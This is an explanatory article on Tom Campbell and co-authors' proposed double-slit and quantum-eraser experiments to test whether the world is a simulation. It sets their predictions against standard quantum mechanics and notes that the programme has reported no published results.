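# Tom Campbell's proposed double-slit experiments to test the simulation hypothesis

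## What did Campbell and his co-authors propose, and on what premise?

In 2017 the physicist Tom Campbell and three co-authors, Houman Owhadi, Joe Sauvageau and David Watkinson, published *On testing the simulation theory*, which proposes laboratory tests of whether the physical world is a computed virtual reality. The tests are variations on the double-slit experiment, the standard demonstration that light and matter behave both as waves and as particles. The authors expect the results of some variations to depend on whether a conscious observer could learn a certain fact, whereas standard quantum mechanics gives the observer no such role. The paper contains no measurements, and its authors describe the experiments as "conceptual".

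### Two versions of the simulation hypothesis

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that a system outside the reality we observe computes that reality. Its best-known modern form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" in 2003. Bostrom assumed that a mind could run on a computer instead of a biological brain. He also assumed that a technologically mature civilisation would have enough computing power for "hugely many ancestor simulations", a phrase that Katsamakas quotes in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024). An ancestor simulation is a re-creation of the civilisation's own past, with conscious people in it.

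Let *f* be the share of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations a mature civilisation runs. Simulated lives then make up *fN*/(*fN* + 1) of all lives like ours. If one civilisation in a thousand matures and each runs a million simulations, *fN* is 1,000, and simulated people outnumber the others a thousand to one. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisation reaches maturity, almost no mature civilisation runs such simulations, or we almost certainly live in one. He did not say which is true or propose an experiment to find out.

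Campbell set out his version of the simulation hypothesis in *My Big TOE* (for "theory of everything"), a trilogy published in 2003. According to Closer to Truth's *T. Campbell's Theory of Everything*, the trilogy takes consciousness to be the fundamental reality and the physical universe to be a virtual one, computed by a "Larger Consciousness System". In this account, human beings are separate units of that consciousness who play the game called life on Earth in order to grow, through their choices, from fear towards love. In *New Quantum Experiments to Test Simulation Hypothesis and its Connection to Consciousness* (PRLog, 2024), a press release from the non-profit centre he founded, Campbell distinguished his view from Bostrom's by saying that consciousness "is not a product of the simulation".

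That difference matters for the experiments because only Campbell's version distinguishes in principle between a person seeing something and a machine registering it. In Bostrom's version, a human brain and a photon detector are both objects inside the simulation. Campbell puts the observer outside it, like a person playing a video game, and the detector inside. Bostrom did allow that simulators might fill in microscopic detail only when a human was about to look, but that would be a way to save computation, and the programmers could use it wherever they liked.

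### Rendering on observation

The whole proposal depends on the premise of rendering on observation, which holds that a simulated world would produce content only when information becomes available for a player to observe. Campbell and his co-authors argue that the system computing the world is finite and so benefits from limiting its computation, just as video games draw only what a player can see. Detection by a machine would not trigger rendering, because the machine is itself part of the simulation and its "detection" is one more step in the internal calculation.

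Campbell and his co-authors add that the system must keep the world consistent and keep the players from detecting that the world is virtual. They expect conflicts the system cannot resolve to occasionally produce "VR indicators and discontinuities", as quoted in a news article, *Controversial Physicists Say They Are About To Test Whether We're Living In* (Felton, 2024). They give wave–particle duality as an example of such a discontinuity. They suggest that an experimenter could either try to establish when rendering happens or make the requirements of consistency and concealment conflict so that a visible glitch must result.

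The step from "finite" to "renders on observation" is weak. A game skips drawing the next room, but it still keeps track of anything there that will matter later, and a laboratory detector that writes to a disk will matter later. Putting off the result saves work only if nobody ever looks. It may even take more work. On a conventional computer, a full description of *n* unresolved two-way alternatives can take 2ⁿ numbers under the ordinary quantum equations, while *n* settled ones take just *n*. Replying that the outside system need not resemble our computers or use those equations undercuts the premise, because the analogy with our computers was the reason for believing it. The premise is therefore a conjecture that has to be judged by its predictions.

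Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible result. A measurement gives one result, and in the textbook account the wave function then "collapses" to match it. The equations do not single out any physical event as the measurement, and physicists have argued for a century about what causes the collapse. Campbell and his co-authors propose that collapse is rendering, and that it happens when the information becomes available to an observer. They think existing experiments already tend to support their view.

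### The physics they build on

In the double-slit experiment, light passes through two narrow slits and falls on a screen. The waves from the two slits reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, producing an interference pattern of bright and dark fringes. But light also arrives in indivisible units called photons. Ma, Kofler and Zeilinger describe in *Delayed-choice gedanken experiments and their realizations* (2014) how Taylor, in 1909, photographed the shadow of a needle in light so dim that on average less than one photon was present at a time. After a three-month exposure, the fringes still appeared. Each photon makes a single dot, and the dots build up into fringes. Later experimenters saw the same wave behaviour in electrons, neutrons, and molecules of about 7,000 atomic mass units.

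Detectors placed at the slits find each particle at just one of them, at random. The fringes disappear, and the screen shows a smooth distribution, which Campbell and his co-authors call a particle pattern. The detectors have supplied which-way information, a physical trace that could reveal which slit a particle went through, whether or not anyone reads it.

Physicists explain the fringes by superposition. At the slits the particle is in a state that combines "left" and "right", each with an amplitude, a number that can be positive or negative (strictly, a complex number). To get the probability of a dot at some point on the screen, they add the amplitudes of the two routes and square the size of the sum. Where the amplitudes are opposite, they cancel and the screen stays dark. Ma and colleagues distinguish this from not knowing which slit the particle went through. If each particle had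 gone through only one slit, no amplitudes would cancel and there would be no fringes.

A trace of the particle's route is enough to destroy the interference fringes. When a particle leaves a mark on something else, the two become entangled, which means they share a joint state that no pair of separate states can describe. Here the joint state combines "left slit, mark L" with "right slit, mark R". The two routes now lead to different final situations, and amplitudes for different final situations do not cancel, so the fringes disappear once the marks differ enough to tell apart. Nobody has to look at the marks, because the calculation does not involve a person.

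In 1978, the American physicist John Wheeler proposed a thought experiment about the timing of a measurement choice. A half-silvered mirror splits a photon's route through an interferometer into two arms. Where the arms meet again, the experimenter can insert a second half-silvered mirror or leave it out. Without the second mirror, one of two detectors fires at random, showing which arm the photon took. With it, the probability that each detector fires depends on the difference in length between the arms and can range from 0 to 1, which is the interferometer's equivalent of fringes. Wheeler proposed making the choice after the photon had passed the first mirror.

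Experimenters have since done this with single photons and with atoms, and the final arrangement of the apparatus determines what they see, however late they choose it. Ma and colleagues conclude that this rules out the naive picture in which every photon starts out as definitely a wave or definitely a particle, to suit the apparatus it will meet. Niels Bohr had already written in 1949 that delaying the choice could not affect the results, since only the complete experimental arrangement matters. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker sounded closer to Campbell when he wrote in 1941 that "the act of noticing", and not the physical interaction, determines which quantity becomes definite. But in his example this depended on where the experimenter puts a photographic plate, which is a fact about the apparatus.

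The last ingredient is the quantum eraser, which Marlan Scully and Kai Drühl proposed in 1982. *Event-by-event simulation of quantum eraser experiments with single photons* (2009) describes a version in which atoms act as markers that label each photon with its path. While the labels exist, there is no interference, even though no one observes them. The interference pattern can be recovered if the experimenter erases the labels by measuring the markers in a way that makes the path permanently unknowable. The fringes appear only after the experimenter sorts the dots on the screen by the result of that measurement, and the unsorted pattern stays smooth.

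### What the authors infer

Campbell and his co-authors read the quantum eraser experiment as evidence that detection is not enough to produce a particle pattern, because the fringes returned once the path could no longer be known, even though the path had been detected. They conclude that the pattern depends on whether which-way data are available to the experimenter. In their account, the system running the simulation computes the dots and the path data together, and only when the records become available to an observer. In this view, delayed choice no longer seems paradoxical, because the system never computed the photon's flight and so no influence has to travel back in time to change it.

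This reading is coherent, but entanglement explains the same experiments just as well without an observer. Scully and Drühl's labels destroy the fringes even when nobody reads them, which seems to be a problem for a theory about conscious observers. Campbell and his co-authors can account for this because they require only that the data be *available*, so an unread label still counts if somebody could read it. Their account therefore depends heavily on what "available" means, which they leave partly open. The questions they list for later experiments include whether a path record still counts if no one can match it to its dot on the screen, whether an unlabelled record counts, and whether an experimenter's imperfect memory has the same effect as a hard drive.

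The marker in an eraser experiment also differs from an ordinary detector. The marker is a single atom or photon, and the experimenter can still choose how to measure it. A detector that has fired has spread its record through an enormous number of atoms, and nobody knows how to reverse that. Because the eraser experiments use such markers, they cannot establish that a detector's click leaves the pattern undecided until someone is able to see the result. Campbell and his co-authors needed new experiments to test that claim. The simplest design detects each particle's path at the slits and makes the data unavailable to anyone; others modify the eraser.

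### The authors and the paper's standing

Press accounts have tended to be imprecise about the authors' credentials. The 2024 press release calls Campbell a "former NASA physicist", and Felton describes the whole group as physicists. The biographies that Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues gave the journal are more exact. Campbell, born in 1944, took a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics in 1966 and a master's in physics at Purdue University in 1968. According to *Thomas Warren Campbell*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, he then began doctoral work in experimental nuclear physics at the University of Virginia but did not complete it. He spent about ten years as an analyst in Army technical intelligence, and VoiceAmerica's promotional biography, *Tom Campbell*, adds twenty years in missile defence. He worked for NASA as a consultant on risk and crew survivability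 in the Ares I rocket programme.

Alongside that career, Campbell has studied altered states of consciousness since the early 1970s, when he helped Robert Monroe, a well-known writer on out-of-body experiences, set up a laboratory. According to the biography on the University of Arizona's *TSC 2026 Speaker* page, out-of-body experience is his "research tool" and the outcome is *My Big TOE*, a trilogy that derives both relativity and quantum mechanics from first principles. Physicists have not accepted any such derivation.

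Owhadi is a mathematician who studies uncertainty and numerical approximation. Caltech lists him as professor of applied and computational mathematics and of control and dynamical systems from 2011, before the paper appeared, and as IBM Professor in the same fields since 2025. Sauvageau has the background closest to the proposed experiments. He earned a doctorate in applied physics from Stony Brook in 1987, researched superconducting quantum devices at the US standards institute NIST, and had a long career in optical instruments. He worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory when the paper came out, but a note in it describes his contribution as a private venture. Although the two men worked at Caltech and NASA, neither institution backed the proposal.

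Watkinson traces the idea to a visit to Scully's team at Texas A&M University, where he went to discuss the delayed-choice quantum eraser. By his account, he learned there that an important variation of the double-slit experiment had never been performed, and this brought him together with Campbell and the others. Before the visit, he had gone to the University of North Carolina to study physics and mathematics, become interested in J. B. Rhine's parapsychology laboratory at nearby Duke, and graduated in psychology. He then worked in film animation, became interested in virtual reality, and formed a group to study Campbell's theory. Campbell presented the experiments in Los Angeles in October 2016, and the paper came out in June 2017.

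The paper appeared in the International Journal of Quantum Foundations, a peer-reviewed quarterly from a philosophy of science centre at Shanxi University in China. The journal launched in January 2015, according to its own *IJQF news*, and its founding editor, Shan Gao, is a philosopher of physics. It advertises debate on controversial questions and publication two months after submission. The authors thank an anonymous referee for detailed comments, so the paper did go through review, but it contained no data, so a referee could check only the reasoning. The journal also posted the manuscript, under the title *On testing the simulation hypothesis*, and invited comments, but none appear beneath it.

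Physicists have mostly ignored the paper. The Psi Encyclopedia, which treats Campbell's ideas respectfully, says that the proposed experiments "have not entered mainstream physics". Felton calls the underlying idea "likely incorrect". Researchers in other fields have cited the paper, sometimes only briefly. Katsamakas, a business scholar, mentions it in one clause of a literature survey as work that "tests the simulation theory", although the 2017 paper only described how one might test it.

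## If a which-way record cannot be read, do the fringes survive?

### Two designs and a definition

The simplest test in *On testing the simulation theory* uses an ordinary double slit with a working detector at each slit but no recording of the detectors' output. Campbell and his co-authors suggest switching off the recording device or unplugging its cables. The detectors still respond to every particle, but nobody can learn afterwards what they registered. The authors count the test as a success if an interference pattern still builds up on the screen.

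In their USB design, the experimenters record the which-way data and later destroy some of it. They save the positions of the dots on the screen to one USB flash drive and the which-way data to another, and repeat the run until they have a set of paired drives. They then pick half of the which-way drives at random and destroy them before anyone reads the screen drives. The destroyed data must not be recoverable from the drives or from the computer that handled it. The test succeeds if the screen drives show an interference pattern only when the matching which-way drive was destroyed.

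Choosing which drives to destroy at random is a good feature. With ten pairs, there are 252 ways to choose five drives, so if five screen drives showed fringes for some unrelated reason, the chance that they matched the five destroyed partners would be 1 in 252. With a few dozen pairs, the chance would be negligible.

Both designs depend on what counts as "available" which-way data. Campbell and his coauthors count data on an objective medium such as a flash drive as available even if nobody looks at them, but not data that somebody merely saw. They imagine one experimenter watching the screen and another watching the which-way detectors, with nothing recorded. They predict an interference pattern, because the which-way data exist only in the second experimenter's memory. If a flash drive records the detector data instead, they predict a particle pattern.

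This rule is odd for a theory in which the world is rendered for conscious observers, because data stored on a drive can affect the result even if nobody looks at it, while a person's knowledge of the path can't. Campbell and his co-authors adopt the rule to avoid the problems with an older idea, associated with the physicist Eugene Wigner, that consciousness causes collapse. The rule is provisional, since the effect of a person's memory is among the questions they leave open.

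| Arrangement | Campbell and co-authors | Standard quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Slit detectors on, nothing records them | Interference pattern | Particle pattern |
| A person watches the slit detectors, nothing records them | Interference pattern | Particle pattern |
| Which-way drive intact when someone reads the screen drive | Particle pattern | Particle pattern |
| Which-way drive destroyed before anyone reads the screen drive | Interference pattern | Particle pattern |

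The unplugged-detector design is hard to build with photons because an ordinary photon counter absorbs the photon it detects, so nothing would reach the screen. An experimenter would have to use electrons or other particles that survive detection, or mark each photon's path without stopping it. The paper also proposes versions with entangled photon pairs, which avoid this problem.

### The standard prediction

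Suppose that a particle passing through slit 1 leaves some marker in state m1, and a particle passing through slit 2 leaves it in state m2. The marker can be anything the particle affects, such as an atom, a detector or the surrounding air. Write ψ1 and ψ2 for the amplitudes to reach a point x on the screen from each slit. The joint state of particle and marker is then (ψ1m1 + ψ2m2)/√2, and the probability of a dot at x is

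P(x) = ½|ψ1|² + ½|ψ2|² + Re[ψ1\*ψ2⟨m1|m2⟩]

The first two terms are the smooth contributions of the separate slits. The last term produces the fringes (Re means "the real part of", and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate). It contains the factor ⟨m1|m2⟩, the overlap of the two marker states, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement could tell them apart perfectly. The formula has no term for a reader or a recording device.

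If the two slits contribute equally to a region of the screen and the average brightness there is set to 1, an overlap of 1 makes the brightness swing between 0 and 2, which gives full fringes. With an overlap of 0.5, it swings between 0.5 and 1.5, so the fringes have half the contrast. The best possible test of the marker would then reveal the slit with certainty half the time and reveal nothing the other half. With an overlap of 0, the brightness is 1 everywhere and there are no fringes.

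Fringes can vanish without any detector. In *Variations of the Double Slit?*, a thread on the moderated discussion site Physics Forums, a lay reader called skewzme asked about Campbell's unplugged-detector design. One reply described putting a quarter-wave plate, a thin optical element that changes polarisation, in each slit. With the plates turned 45 degrees in opposite directions, suitably polarised light leaves one slit left-circularly polarised and the other right-circularly polarised. Those two states have an overlap of 0, so the fringes vanish, even though the plates have changed only the light's polarisation.

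Unplugging a cable therefore comes too late to preserve the fringes, because a detector that responds differently to the two paths has already changed, and its changed state marks the path. Another reply in the thread said that the path "hasn't been recorded, but it has come into existence", because a device in which nothing changed would not be detecting anything.

Destroying a drive does not restore the fringes either, because by then many other things carry a trace of the path. Suppose that 1,000 particles, such as air molecules or photons of heat, have each interacted with the equipment and picked up a faint trace. For each particle, the states corresponding to the two slits have an overlap of 0.99. Measuring one particle could identify the slit with certainty only once in a hundred tries, and its trace alone would barely dim the fringes. But the overlaps of independent traces multiply,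 so all 1,000 together reduce the contrast to 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, of its original value. That is also the chance that measuring all of them would fail to identify the slit. Physicists call this leakage into the surroundings decoherence. Sixty-nine such particles are enough to halve the contrast, and a working detector and computer disturb far more than that.

Destroying the drive would not bring the fringes back, even if it were perfectly contained. Burning or crushing it is a physical process, and under the quantum equations such a process preserves the overlap between two states, provided that the calculation includes everything the drive touches. If "left" and "right" had an overlap of 0 as stored data, the two resulting clouds of smoke and warm air also have an overlap of 0. The fringes therefore stay absent, even though no one could in practice read the path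 from the smoke.

Physicists had answered almost this question before the paper came out. In University of Illinois Physics Van's *Quantum Measurement* (2016), a reader from London proposes tossing a coin to decide whether to examine the recorded path data or destroy them unseen. Physics Van replies that destroying the data in the usual sense would not restore the interference. Removing every trace would, it says, but that is impossible once any ordinary record exists. A reply to batmanandjoker in another Physics Forums thread, *Tom Campbell and his outrageous claim*, makes the same point about burning a written record.

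The idea that consciousness causes collapse gives no reason to expect fringes here either. *Quantum Mechanics May Need Consciousness* (2020) defends that idea against a claim that quantum-eraser experiments had refuted it, arguing that an uncollapsed wave function need not produce visible fringes. The formula above supports this argument, since entanglement alone removes the fringes, without any collapse. A missing interference pattern would therefore count against Campbell's prediction but not against the older idea that consciousness causes collapse.

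### Experiments with unread paths

The cleanest recent test of the formula used single atoms as slits. *Coherent and incoherent light scattering by single-atom wavepackets* (Fedoseev, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Wolfgang Ketterle's group carried out at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and published in Physical Review Letters in July 2025. It revisits a 1920s dispute between Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr. According to Physics World's *Famous double-slit experiment gets its cleanest test yet* (2025), Einstein suggested mounting the slits on springs so that their recoil would reveal each photon's path without destroying the fringes. Bohr replied that any recoil measurement precise enough to reveal the path would blur the slits' positions and wash out the fringes.

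An atom recoils when a photon bounces off it, so the recoil marks which atom scattered the photon. A tightly trapped atom has a well-defined position and so, by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a very uncertain momentum. One photon's kick is small compared with that uncertainty, so the atom's states with and without the kick overlap almost completely. A loosely trapped atom has a better-defined momentum, and the kick shows up more clearly. For two atoms, the overlap in the formula is |⟨β|0⟩|², where 0 is the atom's original state and β its state after the kick. Fedoseev and colleagues derive the same quantity as the fraction of the scattered light that can still interfere.

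Fringes from two atoms would have been too faint to photograph. According to MIT's description of the work, the team instead held more than 10,000 atoms in a nearly perfect lattice of laser light, using dysprosium in one apparatus and lithium in another. Even so, their camera caught only five to ten photons in each cycle, and they repeated the cycle thousands of times. They arranged the measurement so that light still able to interfere cancelled itself out, leaving only the light that could no longer interfere. Then they switched off the lattice and let the atoms spread, which stopped the cancellation and let all the scattered light serve as a reference. Dividing the first signal by the second gave the probability that a photon had left which-way information behind.

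At the setting the group studied most closely, half the light carried path information and half still interfered, which corresponds to the overlap of 0.5 worked out above. The interference weakened when the researchers let each atom's position spread further. Free-floating atoms gave the same results as trapped ones, so the traps did not cause these results.

The camera recorded only the light, and nobody measured the recoil of the atoms. Physics World's summary of the double-slit result as depending on "whether anyone observes it" is therefore misleading here. No flash drive or other medium stored the paths, and the atoms had dispersed long before anyone analysed the images. By Campbell's rule for destroyed drives, all of the light should have interfered.

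Campbell and his co-authors could reply that the recoil in the MIT experiment still counted as available, as they can for the eraser's unread labels. They would then have to explain why the much larger trace in a detector with its cable unplugged does not count, since somebody might examine that too. If unread traces count, the unplugged-detector design should give a particle pattern, as standard theory predicts. Otherwise, the MIT result contradicts Campbell's theory.

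Other experiments have used the same kind of unread marker. *Squeezed-slit Bohr-Einstein Interferometer* (2026) reports a version that uses one rubidium atom, held by a focused laser beam, as the movable slit. The experimenters squeezed the atom's motion to get past the limit that its smallest natural jitter normally sets. *Delayed-choice quantum eraser for the undergraduate laboratory* (2016) describes a version that students can do, using pairs of photons with entangled polarisations.

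The title of a 2025 paper by Jiang, Hochrainer and colleagues, *Subjective nature of path information in quantum mechanics*, might seem to favour Campbell. The paper reports a Vienna experiment in which a laser passes through three crystals in a row, any of which can turn a laser photon into a pair of new photons. The pairs from all three are indistinguishable, so their amplitudes add. The team set the phases so that the three amplitudes were, in effect, −1, +1 and −1. The first two amplitudes then cancel, which suggests that every pair comes from the third crystal. But the last two also cancel, which suggests that every pair comes from the first. The researchers estimated from their counts a 95% probability that a pair came from the third crystal and, grouping the crystals the other way, a 96% probability that it came from the first.

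Those figures cannot both be probabilities of where a pair really originated, because they add up to more than 100%. "Subjective" in the title means that the analyst is free to group the crystals one way or the other. Jiang and colleagues call the quantum description of the system objective, and they did not vary whether anybody saw or recorded a path. The experiment is a reason not to picture a photon as having a definite origin, but it does not support the idea that fringes depend on an observer.

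### The claim that the exact experiment is new

Campbell seems to have treated the outcome as known before he proposed to test it. In an earlier Physics Forums thread, *Is Thomas Campbell's Interpretation of the Double Slit Experiment Valid?*, Fuzzystuff describes a video in which Campbell says that the interference pattern appears if the detectors stay on and the experimenter throws their data away unseen. Most of those who replied called this false. One thought it could be true if reworded to describe a quantum eraser, which discards a very different kind of data.

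The participants in skewzme's thread were harsher. A user called charters wrote that Campbell relies on "his own personal predictions" about experiments, which conflict with quantum mechanics, and then "wiggles out of this" by saying that nobody has done the exact experiment. Charters thought somebody probably had done it by accident, seen no fringes and moved on, because the result was too trivial to publish. Charters added that a physicist who has timed a falling baseball does not time it again while eating a sandwich. A moderator, Nugatory, compared demanding the exact experiment to demanding proof that gravity pulls equally on a kilogram each of two particular steel alloys. Another moderator pointed out that builders test that every day, because skyscrapers would fall if the engineers' calculations were wrong.

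These are forum opinions, mostly posted under pseudonyms, and nobody can check the claim that somebody "probably" did the experiment by accident. One participant, DrChinese, gave better evidence by citing a single-photon teaching demonstration in which the apparatus marks the path, nothing records it and no interference appears. The steel comparison is also fair up to a point, because physicists trust a general law in untested cases when the law treats the differences as irrelevant. Campbell's premise makes recording relevant, so anyone who takes it seriously has a reason to run the experiment once. That is not a reason to expect fringes, because the premise must also fit the cases already tested, and the single atoms and the polarised light both behaved as the formula requires.

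### The programme since 2017

Campbell and his supporters turned to crowdfunding to pay for the experiments. In 2018 he founded the Center for the Unification of Science and Consciousness (CUSAC), the non-profit behind the programme. Progress was slower than they hoped. Skewzme had understood from Campbell that a test would take place within "the next year or so", but results were later due in 2023–24.

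On 31 July 2024, seven years after the proposal was published, CUSAC announced through PRLog that two independent teams were carrying out the first of five experiments. Farbod Khoshnoud led one at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona. The other was at "a top-tier Canadian university" that had chosen to remain anonymous. CUSAC said the experiments were "expected to provide strong scientific evidence" that we live in a simulation, but the press release contained no data.

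The only reported outcome is negative. The Psi Encyclopedia cites a 2026 personal communication from David Chartrand, whom CUSAC's public materials name as its executive director. Chartrand said that seven quantum-erasure experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of Campbell's simulation hypothesis. Polytechnique Montréal may be the unnamed Canadian university, though the entry does not make that connection. Neither Chartrand, CUSAC nor Khoshnoud appears to have published a paper or a statement of results, and the encyclopedia advises treating the claim as provisional.

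The report carries some weight because the head of an organisation set up to promote these experiments has little motive to invent a failure. But the entry does not specify which version failed, how the seven experiments differed or how much fringe contrast the team could have detected, so it is unclear whether the Montréal experiments tested the unplugged detector, the destroyed drives or something else. The entry also says that, as of April 2026, official materials still presented the programme as ongoing. CUSAC's *First-Person Science with David Chartrand*, the page for an online session on 1 May, lists among its topics whether intention can have measurable effects in quantum research and why researchers are using video games. It does not mention the Montréal results.

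## Do the quantum-eraser designs test what they claim to test?

Campbell and his co-authors based their other designs on the delayed-choice quantum eraser, which Kim, Yu and colleagues, including the eraser's co-inventor Marlan Scully, described in *A Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* (2000). In any quantum eraser, the fringes appear only in sorted data, and all three designs get this wrong. The first is still a fair test, though standard theory predicts that it will fail. The second makes a prediction that Kim's measurements had already contradicted. The third treats the ordinary result as evidence of a simulation.

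### What Kim's team measured

Kim and colleagues sent an ultraviolet laser beam through a double slit and into a crystal. The crystal occasionally turned a laser photon into an entangled pair, each with half the original photon's energy. A pair could start in either of two regions of the crystal, 0.7 millimetres apart, one for each slit. One photon of the pair, the signal photon, passed through a lens to a detector, D0. A motor moved D0 sideways to count the arrivals at each position, so it recorded the pattern as a screen would. The other photon, the idler, carried the which-way information because its route depended on where the pair started.

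Each idler route has a half-silvered mirror, which sends half the idlers to D3 or D4. D3 receives idlers from only one region and D4 from only the other, so a click at either shows the path. The remaining idlers meet a second half-silvered mirror, where the two routes cross, and end up at D1 or D2. An idler from either region is equally likely to reach D1 or D2, so a click at either gives no information about the path. The idlers travel 2.5 metres further than the signal photons, so D0 registers each signal photon about 8 nanoseconds before its partner reaches a detector.

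The team used coincidence counting to match each signal photon with its idler. Signal photons with partners at D3 or D4 formed a particle pattern. Those with partners at D1 formed interference fringes, as did those with partners at D2, but the D2 fringes were shifted by half a period. If *x* is the position of D0 and *a* is the distance between adjacent bright fringes, the D1 count follows cos²(π*x*/*a*) and the D2 count follows sin²(π*x*/*a*), apart from an envelope that both share. These two terms add up to 1, so the bright bands of each pattern fill the dark bands of the other.

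Qureshi (2025) illustrates the cancellation in *The Enigma of Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* by replacing the screen with ten detectors. Particles with one erasure result land only on the odd-numbered detectors, and those with the other result only on the even-numbered ones. Each detector therefore collects a tenth of the total, and anyone who ignores the erasure results sees no pattern. Starke, Maziero and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for two slits in *Bohr's complementarity*, a review of the trade-off between fringes and path information.

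Qureshi, who also co-wrote the review, disputes the common view that an experimenter can still choose between path and fringes once the signal photon has landed. He argues that the landing puts the idler into a state from which nobody can learn the path. The two sides disagree about what the photon did before it landed, but they expect the same counts.

The word "erasure" may cause some of the confusion, since it suggests deleting a record. *Delayed-choice quantum eraser for the undergraduate laboratory* points out that the erasing measurement also yields new information, which an experimenter needs to separate the two sets of fringes. In Kim's experiment, that information is whether the idler went to D1 or D2.

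### Why nothing done to the idler can change the total at D0

Kim and colleagues published only the four sorted counts, with no graph of everything that arrived at D0. Their paper therefore does not directly show the unsorted pattern, although the shifted D1 and D2 fringes imply a smooth one. Scarcelli, Zhou and Shih were more explicit in a later paper, *Random Delayed-Choice Quantum Eraser via Two-Photon Imaging*. They chose their slits so that the unsorted light would form no fringes. Light left their crystal over a range of angles about 27 milliradians wide, while neighbouring fringes were at most about 3 milliradians apart. Light from each direction makes slightly displaced fringes, and these add up to a smooth pattern. The sorted fringes still had a contrast of 85% with one pair of slits and 95% with the other.

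Let ψ1 and ψ2 be the amplitudes for a signal photon to reach *x* from the two regions. If every idler goes to a path detector, the probability of an arrival at *x* is ½|ψ1|² + ½|ψ2|². If every idler goes to the eraser instead, D1 accounts for ¼|ψ1 + ψ2|² and D2 for ¼|ψ1 − ψ2|². Their fringe terms have opposite signs and cancel when the two are added, so the total is again ½|ψ1|² + ½|ψ2|².

Fankhauser (2017) analyses Kim's apparatus in *Taming the Delayed Choice Quantum Eraser* and concludes that D0 never shows fringes, whether or not the idlers reach the eraser. He adds that this is consistent with no-signalling, the rule that nobody can send a message just by choosing what to measure on one half of an entangled pair.

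*Quantum erasure with causally disconnected choice* (Ma, Kofler and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in the Canary Islands that kept one photon of each pair on La Palma and sent the other 144 kilometres to Tenerife. A random number generator chose whether to measure the second photon's path or erase the path information, with the timing arranged so that no signal at the speed of light could link the choice to the first photon's measurement. If erasing on Tenerife made fringes visible on La Palma without any sorting, an operator could send a message faster than light by choosing whether to erase. With a long enough detour for the second photon, the message would arrive before the operator had decided what to send. The need for sorting prevents this, because the people on La Palma must wait for the list of results from Tenerife, which can't travel faster than light.

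### Looking for fringes without the coincidence counter

The first eraser design in *On testing the simulation theory* keeps Kim's apparatus but removes the coincidence counter, so the experimenters record only arrivals at D0. A variant keeps the counter but switches off D3 and D4 or their channels. Campbell and his co-authors argue that nobody could then learn the paths, and predict an interference pattern at D0. Standard quantum mechanics predicts a particle pattern in both cases, because the idler marks the path whether or not a counter is connected.

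"On Testing the Simulation Theory" also doesn't specify where the fringes should be. With D3 and D4 off, it predicts that the photons sorted by D1 or D2 will show fringes too. If those fringes stay where Kim found them, the D1 and D2 fringes cancel each other, and half of all the signal photons contribute only a smooth background. The other half would have to supply the whole visible pattern, so its contrast could not exceed 50%. Nothing in the apparatus favours the D1 positions over the D2 positions, either.

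Campbell and his co-authors also suggest running their flash-drive test on the eraser, with the D0 data on one drive and the idler detections, with their coincidence data, on others. They expect the D0 drive to show fringes once the idler drives have been destroyed. Quantum mechanics predicts almost the reverse. While the idler drives survive, anyone can use the D1 and D2 records to sort the fringes out of the D0 data, but destroying those drives makes the fringes permanently unrecoverable.

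Despite these problems, removing the counter is a real test. Fringes in the total count at D0 would contradict quantum mechanics, and a laboratory with a working eraser could look for them at little extra cost. It would first have to rule out poor entanglement between the photons, which also produces fringes in the total count. A simple check is to block one slit, after which either D3 or D4 should stop registering photons. The seven quantum-erasure experiments reported from Montréal may have included this test, but no published account describes it.

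### Predicting erasure from where the photon lands

In Kim's experiment, D0 registers the signal photon before the idler reaches the first half-silvered mirror. The second design adds a microprocessor that reads the signal photon's position and predicts whether the idler's path information will be kept (D3 or D4) or erased (D1 or D2). Overall, each outcome occurs for half the idlers. Campbell and his co-authors use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate the chance of each outcome when the signal photon has landed at *x*.

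They take the kept photons to arrive evenly, with a density of 2*I*₀, and the erased photons to arrive with a density of 4*I*₀cos²(π*x*/*a*), where *I*₀ is a constant. Bayes' rule then gives

P(path kept | *x*) = 1/(1 + 2cos²(π*x*/*a*))

In a dark fringe the cosine is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the idler would be certain to go to a path detector. Campbell and his co-authors acknowledge that this is strange, because the half-silvered mirrors are large objects that could be far away and are supposed to act at random. They say the landing position would seem to decide what the mirrors did later. They argue that rendering on observation would explain this simply, because the system would produce both values together.

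However, the formula applies D1's fringes to every erased photon. Half the erased photons have partners at D2, and their density is 4*I*₀sin²(π*x*/*a*). Averaging the D1 and D2 densities gives 2*I*₀ everywhere, the same as for the kept photons. With that correction, Bayes' rule gives a probability of ½ at every position, so the microprocessor can do no better than chance.

| Position at D0 | Path kept (Campbell and co-authors) | Path kept (standard) | Idler at D1 (standard) | Idler at D2 (standard) |
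|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| *x* = *a*/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *x* = *a*/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The landing position carries some information about the idler. If a photon lands at *a*/2, its idler never reaches D1, so an erased idler must go to D2. But the position doesn't indicate whether the idler will be erased.

This correction does not come from a published critique, but readers can check it against the rates that Kim and colleagues derived. Their data also contradict the uncorrected formula, which implies that no photon landing at *a*/2 has an erased partner, but the D2 coincidences peaked there in 2000. The error does not depend on whether the world is simulated, because Campbell and his co-authors took the two patterns from ordinary quantum optics and left out one of the erased subsets. Their summary of Kim's results lists interference patterns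 for both D1 and D2 but does not mention the shift between them.

There seems to be no journal article criticising the Campbell paper. The closest criticism is a remark by Craig Gidney, who writes a computer-science blog. *Deflating Delayed Choice Quantum Erasure* (Gidney, 2016) explains that nobody ever sees the fringes directly, even when the path information is gone. When a reader asked about Campbell in 2017, Gidney replied that the proposed experiments were "trivial" and the predicted outcomes "incorrect". He gave no details, but his post contains most of the reasons.

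### The switch with a one-minute delay

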